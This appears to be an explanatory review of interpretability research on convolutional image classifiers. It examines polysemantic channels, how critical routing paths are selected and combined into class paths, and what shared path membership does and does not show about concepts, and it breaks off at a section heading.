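# Polysemantic channels and what membership of a critical routing path says about concepts

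## Channels, routing paths and what shared membership might mean

*Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hesse, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) identifies a channel that responds to two unrelated things in a ResNet-50, a neural network that sorts photographs into the thousand ImageNet categories. This single unit near the output, channel 1660, matters for the scores of both "digital clock" and "cauliflower", and the photographs that activate it most strongly include both clocks and cauliflowers.

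Several methods of explaining image classifiers find the few channels that a prediction depends on, either for one photograph or for a whole class of photographs. The list of these channels is called a critical routing path. One interpretation is that a channel on the path for "cauliflower" encodes something about cauliflowers, and that a channel on two paths encodes something the two classes share. This sounds right for two breeds of dog but doubtful for clocks and cauliflowers. Judging it requires some knowledge of what a channel is and how one gets onto a path.

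### From an image to a class score

A convolutional network processes an image in layers. Each layer has a set of filters, which are small blocks of weights learned in training. The layer slides each filter across its input and, at every position, multiplies the weights by the input values beneath them and adds up the products. This produces one grid of numbers per filter, called a channel. The numbers are called activations, and they are large where the input resembles the filter's pattern. *Artificial Neural Networks generated by Low Discrepancy Sequences* (2021) gives edges of different orientations as typical of what such layers compute. A filter in a higher layer takes in all the channels of the layer below, so it can respond to combinations of them, such as curves that form a circle. Authors often write "neuron" or "unit" to mean a channel.

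These networks apply a simple non-linear function between layers, usually the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so at any position a unit is either "on" or "off" (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022, *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*). Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, take a zero to mean that whatever the unit detects is absent from the image. They also prove that, by one standard measure of contribution, a unit at zero adds nothing to the output.

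The last layer computes a score for each class from its inputs, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. Calling a channel important for "cauliflower" means claiming that the cauliflower score would change if the channel changed.

*Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2018) gave routing paths their name. Its method attaches a control gate to every channel, a non-negative number that multiplies the channel's output. VGG-16, a classifier of the time, has about 4,000 such gates. For a single image, the method looks for gate values that keep the prediction the same while pushing most gates towards zero. The channels whose gates stay above zero form the path.

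The word "path" is slightly misleading here, because it refers to a set of channels, some from each layer, rather than a line traced from a pixel to a score. *Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction* (2019) includes connections and weights as well as neurons, and merges the paths of single images into a path for the class. If the class path includes every channel that any image used, it can only grow with each new image, and a clock in the background of one cauliflower photograph may be enough to add a channel. Keeping only the channels that most images used gives a shorter list. Path membership means only that a channel is on the list, whatever rule produced it.

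### Concepts, features and directions

A concept is something a person can name and point to in a picture, such as a wheel or a beak. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. The two often coincide, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of neural networks, uses "feature" for any representation that corresponds to a human-interpretable concept. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered a similar definition but objected that a network may use properties that people do not yet understand. Their working definition, which they admit is slightly circular, is that a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. This matters for class paths because a channel that responds to two things with no common name may still encode one feature, such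 as an arrangement of light and dark that people never had reason to name.

A layer with 512 channels represents each spot of the image with 512 numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with one axis per channel. A feature may lie along a single axis, in which case one channel carries it. It may also lie along a direction between the axes, which combines channels in fixed proportions, such as a lot of channel 12, half as much of channel 90 and a little of channel 301. Elhage and colleagues hold that networks represent features as directions in this sense, though they present this as a well-supported hypothesis and not a settled fact. A method that selects channels works only along the axes, even if the features lie between them.

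A polysemantic channel responds to two or more unrelated features. Black and colleagues show one in the classifier InceptionV1 that seems to respond to dog noses and metal poles, and maybe to boats. Newer designs have them too. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) shows units in the vision transformer DINOv2 that respond most strongly to images with no evident meaning in common.

Whether a unit counts as polysemantic depends largely on what "unrelated" means. In the terms of *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), a unit that responds to knives, forks and spoons is "faceted", because one meaning covers all of them, whereas a unit that responds to dice and poetry is polysemantic. The paper concedes that the distinction is subjective for now. *Understanding AI from the Inside* requires only two distinct concepts, but adds the causal condition that intervening on the activations must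 change the model's behaviour connected with both. A well-made routing path gives some evidence about the causal condition, but none about what the concepts are or how many there are.

Superposition is a property of a whole layer, which represents more features than it has channels. The feature directions cannot all be at right angles, so they overlap, and some channels have to serve several features. Superposition therefore produces polysemantic channels, but these can also arise without it. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give a simple example in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. A layer has two channels, with one feature along each axis. If both feature directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each channel responds to both features. The features are now misaligned with the channel axes, but they are not in superposition, because there are only two of them and their directions are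 still at right angles. The layer has lost no information, and rotating the directions back makes each channel respond to one feature again.

The ReLU acts on each channel separately, which gives features an incentive to align with channels, but Elhage and colleagues warn that this does not guarantee alignment. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) likewise treats having more features than neurons as one cause of polysemanticity among others. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* describes polysemanticity as a local notion, which a single neuron can demonstrate, and superposition as a global one, which requires showing that there are more features than neurons. Channel 1660 alone can therefore show polysemanticity but not its cause, and Hesse and colleagues name both possible causes. The effect on a routing path is the same either way, since the channel appears on both lists.

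### The semantic reading as a chain of claims

Wang and colleagues report "interpretable semantic concepts across nodes on the routing paths". Their evidence mostly concerns all the gates of a layer, or of the whole network, taken together, and shows that the pattern of gates sorts images by class more and more sharply towards the output. Reading a concept off one channel goes a good deal further. The reading does have something in its favour. Some channels plainly do correspond to things with names, the curve detectors of InceptionV1 among them, and when Khakzar and colleagues chose units by their estimated contribution to the output, the top unit for a photograph of a bird turned out to respond to the bird's eye. But the step from path to concept runs together five claims, each of which needs its own support:

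1. The selection method marked the channel for the class.
2. The network's prediction for the class depends on the channel.
3. The channel encodes one concept.
4. That concept is relevant to the class.
5. Two classes that share the channel share the concept.

The method directly supports only the claim about selection. The claim about dependence needs more evidence, because it concerns the network as it ordinarily runs, while the method finds its path with most channels turned down. If two channels do nearly the same job, a sparse path will keep one of them, but removing that one from the full network may change very little because the other is still there. To establish dependence, one has to set the channel to zero in the full network (ablation) and see how the score changes.

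Proving that a class score depends on a channel does not establish what the channel encodes. If zeroing channel 1660 lowers the cauliflower score, the channel may encode florets, both florets and clock digits, or some pattern without a name.

Relevance to a class is also ambiguous, because the class can mean either the object or the photographs that carry its label. Among ImageNet's photographs of the tench, a fish, Wang and colleagues found a cluster of anglers squatting with their catch. A channel that responds to hands could well be on the tench path, even though hands are relevant to the photographs and not to the fish.

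Inferring a shared concept from a shared channel assumes that the channel encodes only one concept. If it does, and that concept is relevant to both classes, then the classes share it. But if the channel encodes two concepts, each class may depend on a different one, such as digits for the clock and florets for the cauliflower, and the classes may have only the channel in common. Path membership cannot detect whether a channel is polysemantic.

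Shi and colleagues similarly grade claims about features on six levels, from a feature being statistically present in a layer to an explanation that predicts what the network will do in cases it was not fitted to. They stress that the levels do not form a universal chain of implications, and that one can recover a direction without learning how the network uses it. Ablating a channel on a path is hard to place on this scale. As an intervention, it resembles the evidence they ask for near the top, but it removes a channel, and nobody has yet identified the feature.

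### What can put one channel on two paths

At least four explanations are available when a channel sits on the paths of two classes, and each leads one to expect different observations.

The semantic reading assumes that classes share a channel because they share a concept. Several dog breeds, for instance, depend on the same channel because they have the same kind of muzzle. The parts of the images that activate the channel should then show the same thing in each class, and the channels that feed it from the layer below should be much the same. Other classes with the same part should also have the channel on their paths. For example, a wheel channel should be on the paths for buses, trucks and tractors, and covering the wheels in a picture should reduce the channel's activation for all of them.

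A reused channel represents one feature in one class and a different feature in the other. Hesse and colleagues give the example of a beak and a car mirror, which rarely occur together, so the network seldom has to handle both at once. The photographs that activate the channel should then fall into separate groups, and the channel should receive input from different lower channels in each class. Hesse and colleagues and Bağcı and colleagues both build methods on this difference in input. Reuse also requires something else in the network to determine which feature is present. Black and colleagues imagine one neuron for cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and another for dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. When both are active, they can activate a unit for cars without activating the units for their other meanings. Two classes that share a reused channel should therefore differ in the other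 channels active alongside it.

There are also channels that every class needs. Nearly all objects have edges, so an edge channel may encode one clear feature yet reveal nothing about the two classes being compared. Such a channel would probably appear on the paths of randomly chosen classes, mostly in the early layers, and removing it would probably lower accuracy for all classes. *Distilling Critical Paths in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) is at least consistent with this difference between early and higher layers. Its method searches the higher layers for class-specific neurons, and in preliminary tests it could discard 90 per cent of the neurons there and still distinguish a single class from the rest fairly well.

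A channel may also be on the path as an artefact of selection. Khakzar and colleagues showed that a search for the smallest set of units that reproduces the prediction can pick units that were at zero on the original image and became active only after the search had removed others. Such a unit played no part in the original prediction, whatever it encodes. To the extent that selection is arbitrary, classes will also share channels by chance. If 50 of a layer's 512 channels were picked at random for each of two classes, the classes would share about five on average (50 × 50 / 512, a calculation and not a measurement of any network). Membership of this kind should change with the starting values of the gates, the threshold or the choice of method, and ablating the channel in the full network should barely change the score.

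These explanations can apply to the same channel, which might respond to wheels in trucks and buses and to florets in cauliflowers. Whether classes share a concept or only a channel also depends on how finely one divides concepts. A car wheel and a clock face are unrelated as objects, but both are discs with lines running out from the centre. Whether a channel that responds to such discs is polysemantic depends on whether one counts the disc as a concept.

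## How a channel is selected for a path

A channel can end up on a path for reasons that have little to do with what it encodes, and how often this happens depends on the selection rule. Distillation Guided Routing, introduced by Wang and colleagues in 2018, shrinks the whole network to the channels needed to preserve its prediction. Effective-path extraction, a rival method from 2019, leaves the network unchanged and traces the predicted class's score back to the units that produced it. Both methods give a path for a single image, so a path for a class also requires a rule for combining the paths of individual images.

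### Learning the gates

Wang and colleagues call a channel critical if setting it to zero would badly damage the network's performance. Testing every combination of channels is out of the question, so they learn the values of the control gates by small adjustments. The network's own weights stay fixed. For one photograph the procedure is:

1. Run the photograph through the original network and record the probability it gives to each of the 1,000 classes.
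2. Set every gate to 1, which leaves the network unchanged.
3. Calculate a loss, move all the gates slightly in the direction that lowers it, and clip any gate that leaves the range from 0 to 10.
4. Make 30 such adjustments.
5. Of the settings that gave the same top class as the original network, choose the one with the lowest loss. If there is none, reset every gate to 1, so that the whole network counts as the path.

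The loss has two terms:

loss = −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ + 0.05 × Σ λₖ

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities that the original network and the gated network give to class i, and λₖ is the value of gate k. The first term, the cross-entropy, is lowest when the gated network reproduces the original probabilities. The second term penalizes the sum of all the gates, which pushes them towards zero.

The formula does not refer to concepts. Classes enter it only as the network's own output probabilities, and the method never uses the correct label, so it finds paths for wrong predictions as readily as for right ones. If the original network gave a photograph 70 per cent for "cauliflower" and 20 per cent for "broccoli", the gated network has to reproduce both numbers, not just the one for the predicted class. A channel can therefore be selected for the path of a cauliflower photograph because it supports the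 broccoli score or lowers the score of some third class.

Before the first adjustment, the gated network is identical to the original, so the cross-entropy is already at its minimum and has zero gradient for every gate. Only the penalty acts, and it lowers every gate by the same amount, whatever the channel encodes. The gates start to differ once this shrinking has disturbed the prediction, because the cross-entropy then counteracts the penalty on gates that help restore the original prediction. The method therefore measures how useful a channel is for repairing a weakened network, which may be close to what the channel contributed to the intact network but is not the same quantity.

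The penalty also works slowly. Wang and colleagues use a step size of 0.1 and a momentum of 0.9, so nine tenths of each adjustment carries over into the next. With these settings, a gate that has no effect on the prediction would reach zero only at the 29th of the 30 adjustments, and after 25 it would still be at about 0.17 (calculated from the published settings, not a reported result). Whether a channel with no effect counts as part of the path may therefore depend on when the search stops and what threshold is used. Wang and colleagues count every gate above zero in their illustration of the method, and elsewhere mention a threshold without specifying its value.

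They rule out negative gates because these would reverse a channel's output and change the network drastically. They allow gates above 1, to compensate for the changes in activation that the other gates cause. A gate of 1.2 makes a channel 20 per cent stronger than it was when the network classified the photograph. The path therefore reproduces the prediction in an altered network, where some channels are missing, others are weaker and a few may be stronger than normal.

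The average path in VGG-16 kept 13.5 per cent of the network's 4,224 convolutional channels, or about 570. In their *Supplementary Material*, Wang, Su and colleagues give 12.0 per cent for ResNet-50 and 22.4 per cent for AlexNet, an older and smaller classifier. The ResNet-50 figure is not quite comparable with the one for VGG-16, because ResNet-50 groups its layers into 16 blocks and has gates only at the block outputs. Channels inside a block therefore cannot be on a path, however much the prediction depends on them.

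The gated networks classify exactly as many images correctly as the full networks because the procedure accepts only settings that keep the top class, so their accuracy is not evidence for the paths. In the main paper, Wang and colleagues also tried removing the channels with the weakest activations, 2 per cent at a time, until the top class changed. This search stopped with 89 per cent of VGG-16's channels still in place. A path of 570 channels and one of 3,700 can both keep the prediction, and which one a researcher finds depends on the penalty and the search procedure.

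Wang and colleagues wanted most gates near zero partly because sparse models are commonly said to be easier to interpret. The evidence does not fully support this claim for individual channels. *Toward Transparent AI* (2022), a survey of methods for interpreting the insides of neural networks, agrees that sparsity simplifies the analysis of connections between neurons, but cites work on pruned networks that found no gain in the interpretability of single neurons. *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (2025) reported that moderate pruning can bring a network's attention closer to a human's, while aggressive pruning blurs the boundaries between concepts and merges dissimilar visual patterns even though accuracy remains high. These results may not apply to gates, because both works concern permanently pruned networks, whereas gates act on one image and leave the weights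 unchanged. Still, they are a reason not to assume that the channels left on a short path are the ones with clear meanings.

### Tracing back from the predicted class

*Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction* borrows its approach from software engineering, where programmers profile a program to find which blocks of code it runs most often. The method extracts effective paths without any learning, starting with the unit for the predicted class in the last layer. That unit's value is a sum of products, each an input multiplied by its weight. The method ranks the products and keeps the smallest set whose sum reaches a share θ of the unit's value, with θ normally 0.5. It then does the same for each input it has kept, and so on back to the first layer.

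Suppose a unit has the value 10, the sum of the products 4, 3, 2.5, 2 and −1.5. With θ at 0.5 the target is 5, so the method keeps the inputs that produced the 4 and the 3. With θ at 0.9 the target is 9, so it also keeps the input that produced the 2.5. It would never keep the input that produced the −1.5, because a negative product moves the sum away from the target. An effective path therefore records only evidence in favour. A channel that provides evidence against broccoli could be on a photograph's path under Distillation Guided Routing but missing from its effective path.

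The ranking also excludes any unit whose value was zero, because a zero product adds nothing to the sum. Every unit on an effective path was therefore active when the network classified the image, and no gates strengthened or weakened its activation. This method is the safer of the two for describing what the network did with a particular image.

The rule's weak point is the share θ, which applies to each unit separately. If the kept inputs supply half of the class score, and their own kept inputs supply half of each of them, the units two layers down account for at least a quarter of the score. Ten layers down, the guaranteed share is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. The real share may be much larger, but the rule does not guarantee it. The choice of θ also had nothing to do with concepts. Effective paths were designed to detect adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to fool the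 classifier. Detection worked about equally well for any θ between 0.5 and 1, and the researchers chose 0.5 to save storage and time. Paths at 0.3 were about a tenth of the size of paths at 1.

In a convolutional layer, each unit on an effective path is one position in one channel's grid, and the path also includes the individual connections that feed it. The same channel may therefore be on the path at the centre of the photograph and off it everywhere else. Listing the channels on a path requires deciding how many of a channel's positions must be on it. If one is enough, early channels will qualify very easily, because each channel in the first layers of VGG-16 has about 50,000 positions.

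### From image paths to class paths

The simplest class path is the union of the image paths. *Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction* computes this union over all the training images of a class that the network classifies correctly. The class path is so much larger than the path of any one image that their Jaccard overlap would be close to zero, even for a typical image of the class.

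Unions grow like this because even a rarely used channel is likely to be on the path of at least one image in a large set. Suppose a channel is on the path of only 1 per cent of a class's images. If the images are independent, the chance that the channel is missing from the paths of all 100 images in a sample is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, so it has about a 63 per cent chance of entering the union. With 500 images, the chance is over 99 per cent. If the channel is equally rare in a second class, and each union covers 100 images, it will be on both class paths about 40 per cent of the time (0.63 × 0.63). Anyone who then looked for a concept shared by the two classes would be trying to explain a channel that is on the path of only 1 per cent of the images in each.

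A frequency threshold avoids this. Hesse and colleagues estimate how much each channel in a layer contributed to the class score, divide this by the total for the layer, and count the channel as relevant to an image if its share exceeds a set value τ. The channel is relevant to the class if this happens in more than a fraction p of the class's images. They use the rule to list the relevant channels in a single layer and do not call the result a path, but the same rule would also work for combining image paths. If p were 75 per cent, the channel in the example would have to appear on at least 76 of the 100 images to be included. It is expected to appear on only one, so it has almost no chance of inclusion.

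A threshold also discards channels that matter a great deal to part of a class. When Wang and colleagues grouped photographs of acoustic guitars by their paths, one group showed singers on a stage and another showed guitars from the front. A channel that the network needs for every stage photograph, and for no other, would fail a 75 per cent threshold unless stage photographs made up more than three quarters of the class. The union would include it. Neither rule is simply better. The union includes any channel the network ever needs for the class, but the semantic reading requires something closer to the threshold, which keeps only the channels the network usually needs.

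*DRNet* (2019), a method for running only the part of a network that a given task needs, learns gates with the same method and settings as Wang and colleagues, then averages them over 100 images of each class. The average keeps information that a yes-or-no list discards, but it combines how often a gate is nonzero with how large it is. An average of 0.05 could come from a gate of 0.05 on every image, 1 on five images and 0 on the rest, or 5 on one image and 0 on the rest.

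*DRNet* then selects the channels whose averages pass a very low threshold, which is 0.006 for VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. One image with a gate of 0.6 is enough to reach this if the other 99 gates are zero, so a single image could put a channel on a class path, and in practice the rule can behave much like a union. Failures of the search can also affect the result. When no gate setting preserves the prediction, every gate for that image goes back to 1. One such image in 100 would raise every channel's average to at least 0.01, and the whole network would pass. (The 0.6 and 0.01 figures are calculated from the published settings.) Such failures cannot have been common in the experiments, since *DRNet* ran only about a third of the channels for typical pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. In a separate comparison of handwritten digits, *DRNet* counts any channel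 with an average above zero, which amounts to a union.

Some methods select channels for a whole class without finding paths for individual images. *Distilling Critical Paths in Convolutional Neural Networks* scores each filter for a class by multiplying its average activation by a measure of how strongly the class score responds to small changes in the filter's output. In each of the last six convolutional layers of VGG-16, it keeps the top 10 per cent, or 52 of 512 filters. This number is the same for every class, however many filters the network relies on for it. In the lower layers, the method keeps all the filters for every class, on the grounds that they detect general features such as edges and colours. This is reasonable if the aim is a smaller network, but any two classes then share all their lower channels by construction, so we can learn nothing from that overlap.

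The table applies each rule to the rare channel from the calculation above, which is on the path of one image in 100.

| Rule | Is the rare channel on the class path? |
|---|---|
| Union of image paths | Yes, if that image is in the sample |
| Average gate, threshold 0.006 | Yes, if its gate on that image is at least 0.6 |
| Frequency threshold of 75 per cent | No |

### Units that were off in the original network

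A more basic problem with the image paths themselves is that they can include units that were originally inactive. Khakzar and colleagues traced this to what they call the pruning objective, the aim of finding the smallest set of units that reproduces the network's response. A small invented network shows how this happens.

| Unit | Original network | After removing B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
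| B | 1 | 0 |
| C = 2A − 3B, or zero if negative | 0 | 2 |
| D = 2B | 2 | 0 |
| Class score = C + D | 2 | 2 |

In the original network, the score comes from B through D. Unit C is off because the negative weight from B outweighs the input from A. If the search removes B, D goes to zero, but C is no longer suppressed and happens to supply the same score. The search can then return A and C as the path because they reproduce the output, although neither contributed to it in the original network.

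Khakzar and colleagues designed a deliberately bad algorithm to test how many originally inactive units pruning could select. It repeatedly estimates how much each unit matters to the output and removes the least important unit whose activation is not zero. An ordinary pruning method would remove the inactive units first, because their estimated importance is zero. This algorithm leaves them in place, so they can become active as other units are removed. When Khakzar and colleagues ran it on VGG-16 with 1,000 ImageNet photographs, about 69 per cent of the units in the selected top tenth had originally been inactive.

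This result shows that the pruning objective permits such paths, but not that a sensible method would find them. For Distillation Guided Routing, the corresponding figure was only about 8 per cent when the gates started at 1. When the gates started at random values between 0 and 1, the paths diverged much further from the units that had been active. Wang and colleagues started the gates at 1 without discussing the choice, and Khakzar and colleagues think that starting value explains why the resulting paths looked meaningful.

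The penalty limits the sum of the gates, regardless of how many channels share it. If two channels do exactly the same job, gates of 0.5 and 0.5 give the same penalty and prediction as gates of 1 and 0, so the loss is the same. When both gates start at 1, they receive the same adjustments and stay equal, but after an unequal start the search may drop one channel and keep the other. On a poster about their work, Khakzar and colleagues similarly conclude that many paths must satisfy the objective, because different pruning methods found paths that did not overlap.

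An error rate of 8 per cent may be tolerable when comparing whole paths, but it is more serious for a claim about one channel, because about one unit in twelve on the path would have had no part in the original prediction. The figure may not apply to channels, however. Wang and colleagues give each channel one gate, while Khakzar and colleagues describe one gate for each neuron and do not specify whether a neuron is a whole channel or a single position within it. The difference matters because a channel is inactive only if it is zero everywhere in the image. In the last convolutional layers of VGG-16, a channel has 196 positions, and a single position will be zero far more often than all 196 together. If the gates were on single positions, the share of wholly inactive channels on a path found with Wang and colleagues' method could well be below 8 per cent, but the published figure is not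 enough to determine it.

### Selecting by contribution

Khakzar and colleagues instead propose ranking the units by their contribution to the output of the intact network and keeping the top share. Their simpler measure estimates how much removing a single unit would change the output. It multiplies the unit's activation by the gradient, which is the rate at which the output responds to small changes in that activation, and takes the absolute value. The deliberately bad algorithm uses the same score. It is bad because it protects inactive units and recalculates the scores after every removal, in a network that resembles the original less and less. The contribution method calculates the scores once, without changing the network.

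Removing one unit at a time can miss units that back each other up. If either of two units is enough to bring a score to its ceiling, removing one changes nothing, so each seems to contribute zero, although removing both would lower the score. The Shapley value accounts for this by averaging a unit's effect over every possible combination of the other units in its layer. A layer of 512 units has 2⁵¹¹ such combinations, far too many to compute, so Khakzar and colleagues approximate the value with integrated gradients. This method raises the activations from zero to their actual values in 50 steps and adds up each unit's effect along the way. In the example, it would give each of the two units half the credit.

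Both measures multiply by the activation, so an inactive unit gets exactly zero. The resulting paths therefore exclude inactive units by definition, which is not an experimental success. The simpler measure ignores the sign, so a unit that strongly lowered the class score can rank near the top, while integrated gradients keeps the sign and would rank the same unit at the bottom.

Researchers still have to choose the size of the path. Khakzar and colleagues mostly keep 10 per cent of the units in VGG-16 and 30 per cent in ResNet-50. These units need not be able to produce the prediction by themselves, and when Khakzar and colleagues analyse a path, they hold all the other units at their original values instead of setting them to zero. Their path consists of the highest-ranked units, whereas the path Wang and colleagues describe is meant to work as a smaller network. Researchers use the same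 word for both, and a channel can easily belong to one and not the other.

Most of the tests that support the contribution method are about pixels. Khakzar and colleagues use a path to mark the parts of an image that matter most, delete those parts, retrain the network and measure how far its accuracy falls. On CIFAR-10, the average accuracy score after deletion was 0.574 with integrated gradients applied to units and 0.741 with the same method applied directly to pixels, so using units identified pixels that the network needed more. This is good evidence that the selected units, as a group, respond to the right places in the image, but it reveals little about what any one of them encodes. The only evidence about that is pictures of single units, such as one that responds to a bird's eye. Even Distillation Guided Routing did reasonably well on this kind of evidence when its gates started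 at 1, since its top unit responds to feathers.

A channel's contribution also doesn't show whether the channel does the same thing in every image. Hesse and colleagues selected channels by contribution too, multiplying activation by gradient, and channel 1660 was selected for both "digital clock" and "cauliflower".

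## What similar and distinct class paths have been taken to show

The strongest evidence for the semantic reading comes from comparing whole paths, not from single channels like 1660. Studies from 2018 to 2020 found that images of one class tend to have similar paths, that similar classes have more similar paths than dissimilar ones, and that paths differ more towards the output, where channels respond to parts of objects rather than edges. These patterns would be unlikely if paths had no connection to concepts.

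### Paths that sort images by class

Wang and colleagues examined whether gate values in VGG-16 group images by class, using all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, 50 from each class. For each layer, they treated an image's gate values as a point in a space with one axis per channel. They then plotted the points in two dimensions with t-SNE, which tries to keep neighbouring points together. The higher the layer, the better the plot separated the classes. AlexNet and ResNet-50 showed the same trend, though it was weaker in AlexNet.

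Wang and colleagues also ran two clustering algorithms on the gate values, without the labels, and scored how well the resulting groups matched the true classes. Homogeneity is high if each group contains only one class, and completeness is high if each class ends up in only one group. Both scores rose through the 13 convolutional layers, on a plot that runs from 0.4 to 0.8. Neither score corrects for chance. Dealing the 50,000 images at random into 1,000 groups of 50 would give about 0.44 on both, since knowing an image's group would narrow its class down to 50 at most. (This calculation assumes 1,000 groups, a number the paper does not specify.) The gates of the lowest layers may therefore contain little information about class. The rise towards the output is still real, because the chance score would be the same in every layer.

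Paths also differ within a class in ways that make sense to a human viewer. Among the bald eagles, one group of photographs with similar paths showed mainly heads, and another showed single birds perched against a clear background. Among the car wheels, one group showed wheels with the body of the car, and another showed a single wheel from the front. One tench photograph that was turned on its side had a drastically different path. The paths evidently depend on how a photograph is laid out as well as on what is in it.

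Wang and colleagues then asked people to judge the groupings. They picked 100 classes at random and grouped each class's photographs in different ways, and four paid raters per class chose the grouping whose photographs looked more alike. The raters preferred grouping by path to grouping by the activations of the last pooling layer, by 52 per cent to 22, and the rest saw no difference. The preference is clear, but the path includes gates from every layer while the activations came from only one, so the raters may have been responding to information from the lower layers rather than to the selection of critical channels. The fairer comparison was with the Feedback Network, an earlier method that also learns gates, and there the raters preferred grouping by path by only 38 per cent to 35. That is a lead of 12 in 400 judgements. If the judgements were independent, raters with no preference would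 produce a lead at least that large, in either direction, about half the time.

The result that comes closest to showing a shared concept involves two classes of cat. Wang and colleagues slightly altered a photograph of a tabby cat so that VGG-16 would assign it to another class, then compared its gate values with those of the original and of 50 photographs from the target class. When the target was "car wheel", the altered photograph's path diverged from the original's in the higher layers and came to resemble the paths of car wheels. When the target was "tiger cat", the path hardly diverged, because the paths of the two cat classes overlapped.

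The fur and ears that both cats share would explain this overlap, but so would the selection method, because a path has to preserve the scores of the runner-up classes as well as the top class. If VGG-16 assigns substantial probability to both classes when shown a photograph of either cat, the two paths would overlap even if the network used entirely different channels to recognise each cat.

### Overlap between class paths

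*Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction* compares the paths of whole classes directly. In LeNet, a small network that reads handwritten digits, the paths of two digits had an average Jaccard overlap of about 0.5, which for paths of equal size means that each shares two thirds of its members with the other. The digit 1 had the most distinctive path, with an average overlap of about 0.35, and the paths of 5 and 8 were the most similar, at 0.6. The researchers attribute both results to the shapes of the digits. This is plausible, but they counted connections between individual positions, not channels, so two digits whose strokes cross the same part of the picture can share connections in the first layer regardless of what the channels there encode.

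They found a similar pattern in CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes that its makers also sorted into larger groups. For 15 classes from three of these groups (vehicles, outdoor scenes and flowers), paths overlapped more within a group than between groups, although the method had no access to the grouping. This is good evidence that paths reflect some kind of similarity, but the overlap could come from shared concepts or from shared colours and backgrounds, because flowers resemble other flowers in all these respects.

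The researchers also merged the class paths of ResNet-50 one at a time, and the merged path grew rapidly over the first 50 classes and slowly after that. They connect this with the roughly 100 basic categories in ImageNet, but the slowdown is weak evidence for that connection because any union grows more slowly as it fills up. If each class used a random tenth of a pool of connections, 50 classes would already cover over 99 per cent of it (1 − 0.9⁵⁰). Their measurements during training are more informative. They trained a ResNet from random weights, extracted class paths at several stages, and found that after an early phase the classes came to rely on increasingly different weights. To that extent, the distinctness of the paths comes from training and is not simply a product of the architecture.

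*Distilling Critical Paths in Convolutional Neural Networks* makes the strongest claim, that the paths of different classes are "almost exclusive" in the higher layers. Its evidence comes from VGG-16 trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. The filters that contributed most to "cat" contributed much less to other classes, and images that strongly activated them in visualizations looked like cats. With only 52 filters left in each of the last six layers, the network recognised 98.6 per cent of the images of its class and wrongly accepted 11.0 per cent of the others.

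If ten classes are equally common, 1,000 images include 100 of the right class and 900 of other classes. The reduced network would accept about 99 of the 100 and also about 99 of the 900, so about half of the images it accepted would be from other classes (calculated from the published rates). The 52 filters clearly contain a lot of information about the class, but they do not detect it cleanly. The size of the overlap between two class paths was never measured.

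Hu, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Architecture Disentanglement for Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether path similarity can explain a network's mistakes. They learned gates for each class rather than for each image. Their loss penalizes strong activations and departures from the original output in every layer, and rewards a high score for the class at the network's output. They then rounded each gate to 0 or 1, which left a list of channels that they call a sub-architecture. They did this for four networks, each trained once on ImageNet and once on Places365, a set of scene photographs.

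A sub-architecture can output its own class whatever the image shows, so its accuracy on photographs of that class, usually over 90 per cent, is not evidence of understanding. Hu and colleagues therefore combined photographs from four classes into one picture and measured what share of the activated pixels lay on the photograph of the right class. In VGG-16 this share began to rise at the eighth layer and peaked in the last two, so in the later layers the channels kept for a class, as a group, favoured that class.

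For images the network misclassified, researchers compared the sub-architecture of the correct class with that of the class the network chose and with those of all other classes.

| Network | ImageNet, mistaken class | ImageNet, other classes | Places365, mistaken class | Places365, other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 78.6% | 73.7% | 81.9% | 78.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 59.4% | 57.1% | 65.5% | 60.3% |
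| DenseNet-121 | 53.4% | 51.4% | 44.0% | 42.0% |
| DARTS-Net | 60.0% | 53.0% | 62.0% | 56.0% |

The mistaken class had the more similar sub-architecture in all eight comparisons, across architectures and datasets, by between 1.9 and 7.1 percentage points. Similar paths may not cause the mistakes, though, because classes that look alike would both have similar paths and be easy to confuse. *Semantic Depth Matters* (2025) uses a network's confusions as one of its measures of class similarity, and on that view Hu and colleagues showed that two measures of similarity agree.

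### Rotating the gate values

Even where paths sort images perfectly by class, the clustering results are limited because they depend on distances between lists of gate values, and these distances are the same whichever axes one uses. More data would not remove this limitation.

In a layer with two channels, one image might have the gate values (1, 0) and another (0, 1). The distance between them is √2, or about 1.41. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees changes the values to (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), but the distance is still 1.41. Each new number is a mixture of both gates. With 512 channels, a rotation can make every number a mixture of all 512 gates without changing any distances. K-means and t-SNE ordinarily use only distances, so after the rotation k-means would find the same groups and t-SNE would draw the same map. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural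 networks* (2025) notes that its own measure, which compares layers by the nearest neighbours of each image, has the same property.

Successful clustering can show only that the gates of a layer, taken together, contain information about class. They would also contain this information if each class had its own combination of channels while every single channel was used for several unrelated classes. Clustering does not prove that each channel encodes a concept, because the same reasoning would prove that every arbitrary mixture of channels encodes one too.

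This objection does not apply to how the paths were found or to their Jaccard overlap. Gates act on individual channels, so the fact that a short list of channels can preserve a prediction is a fact about those channels. Jaccard overlap depends on which channels are on two lists, and a rotation would change the lists. But overlap is hard to interpret without knowing how much to expect between unrelated lists.

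### How much overlap chance would produce

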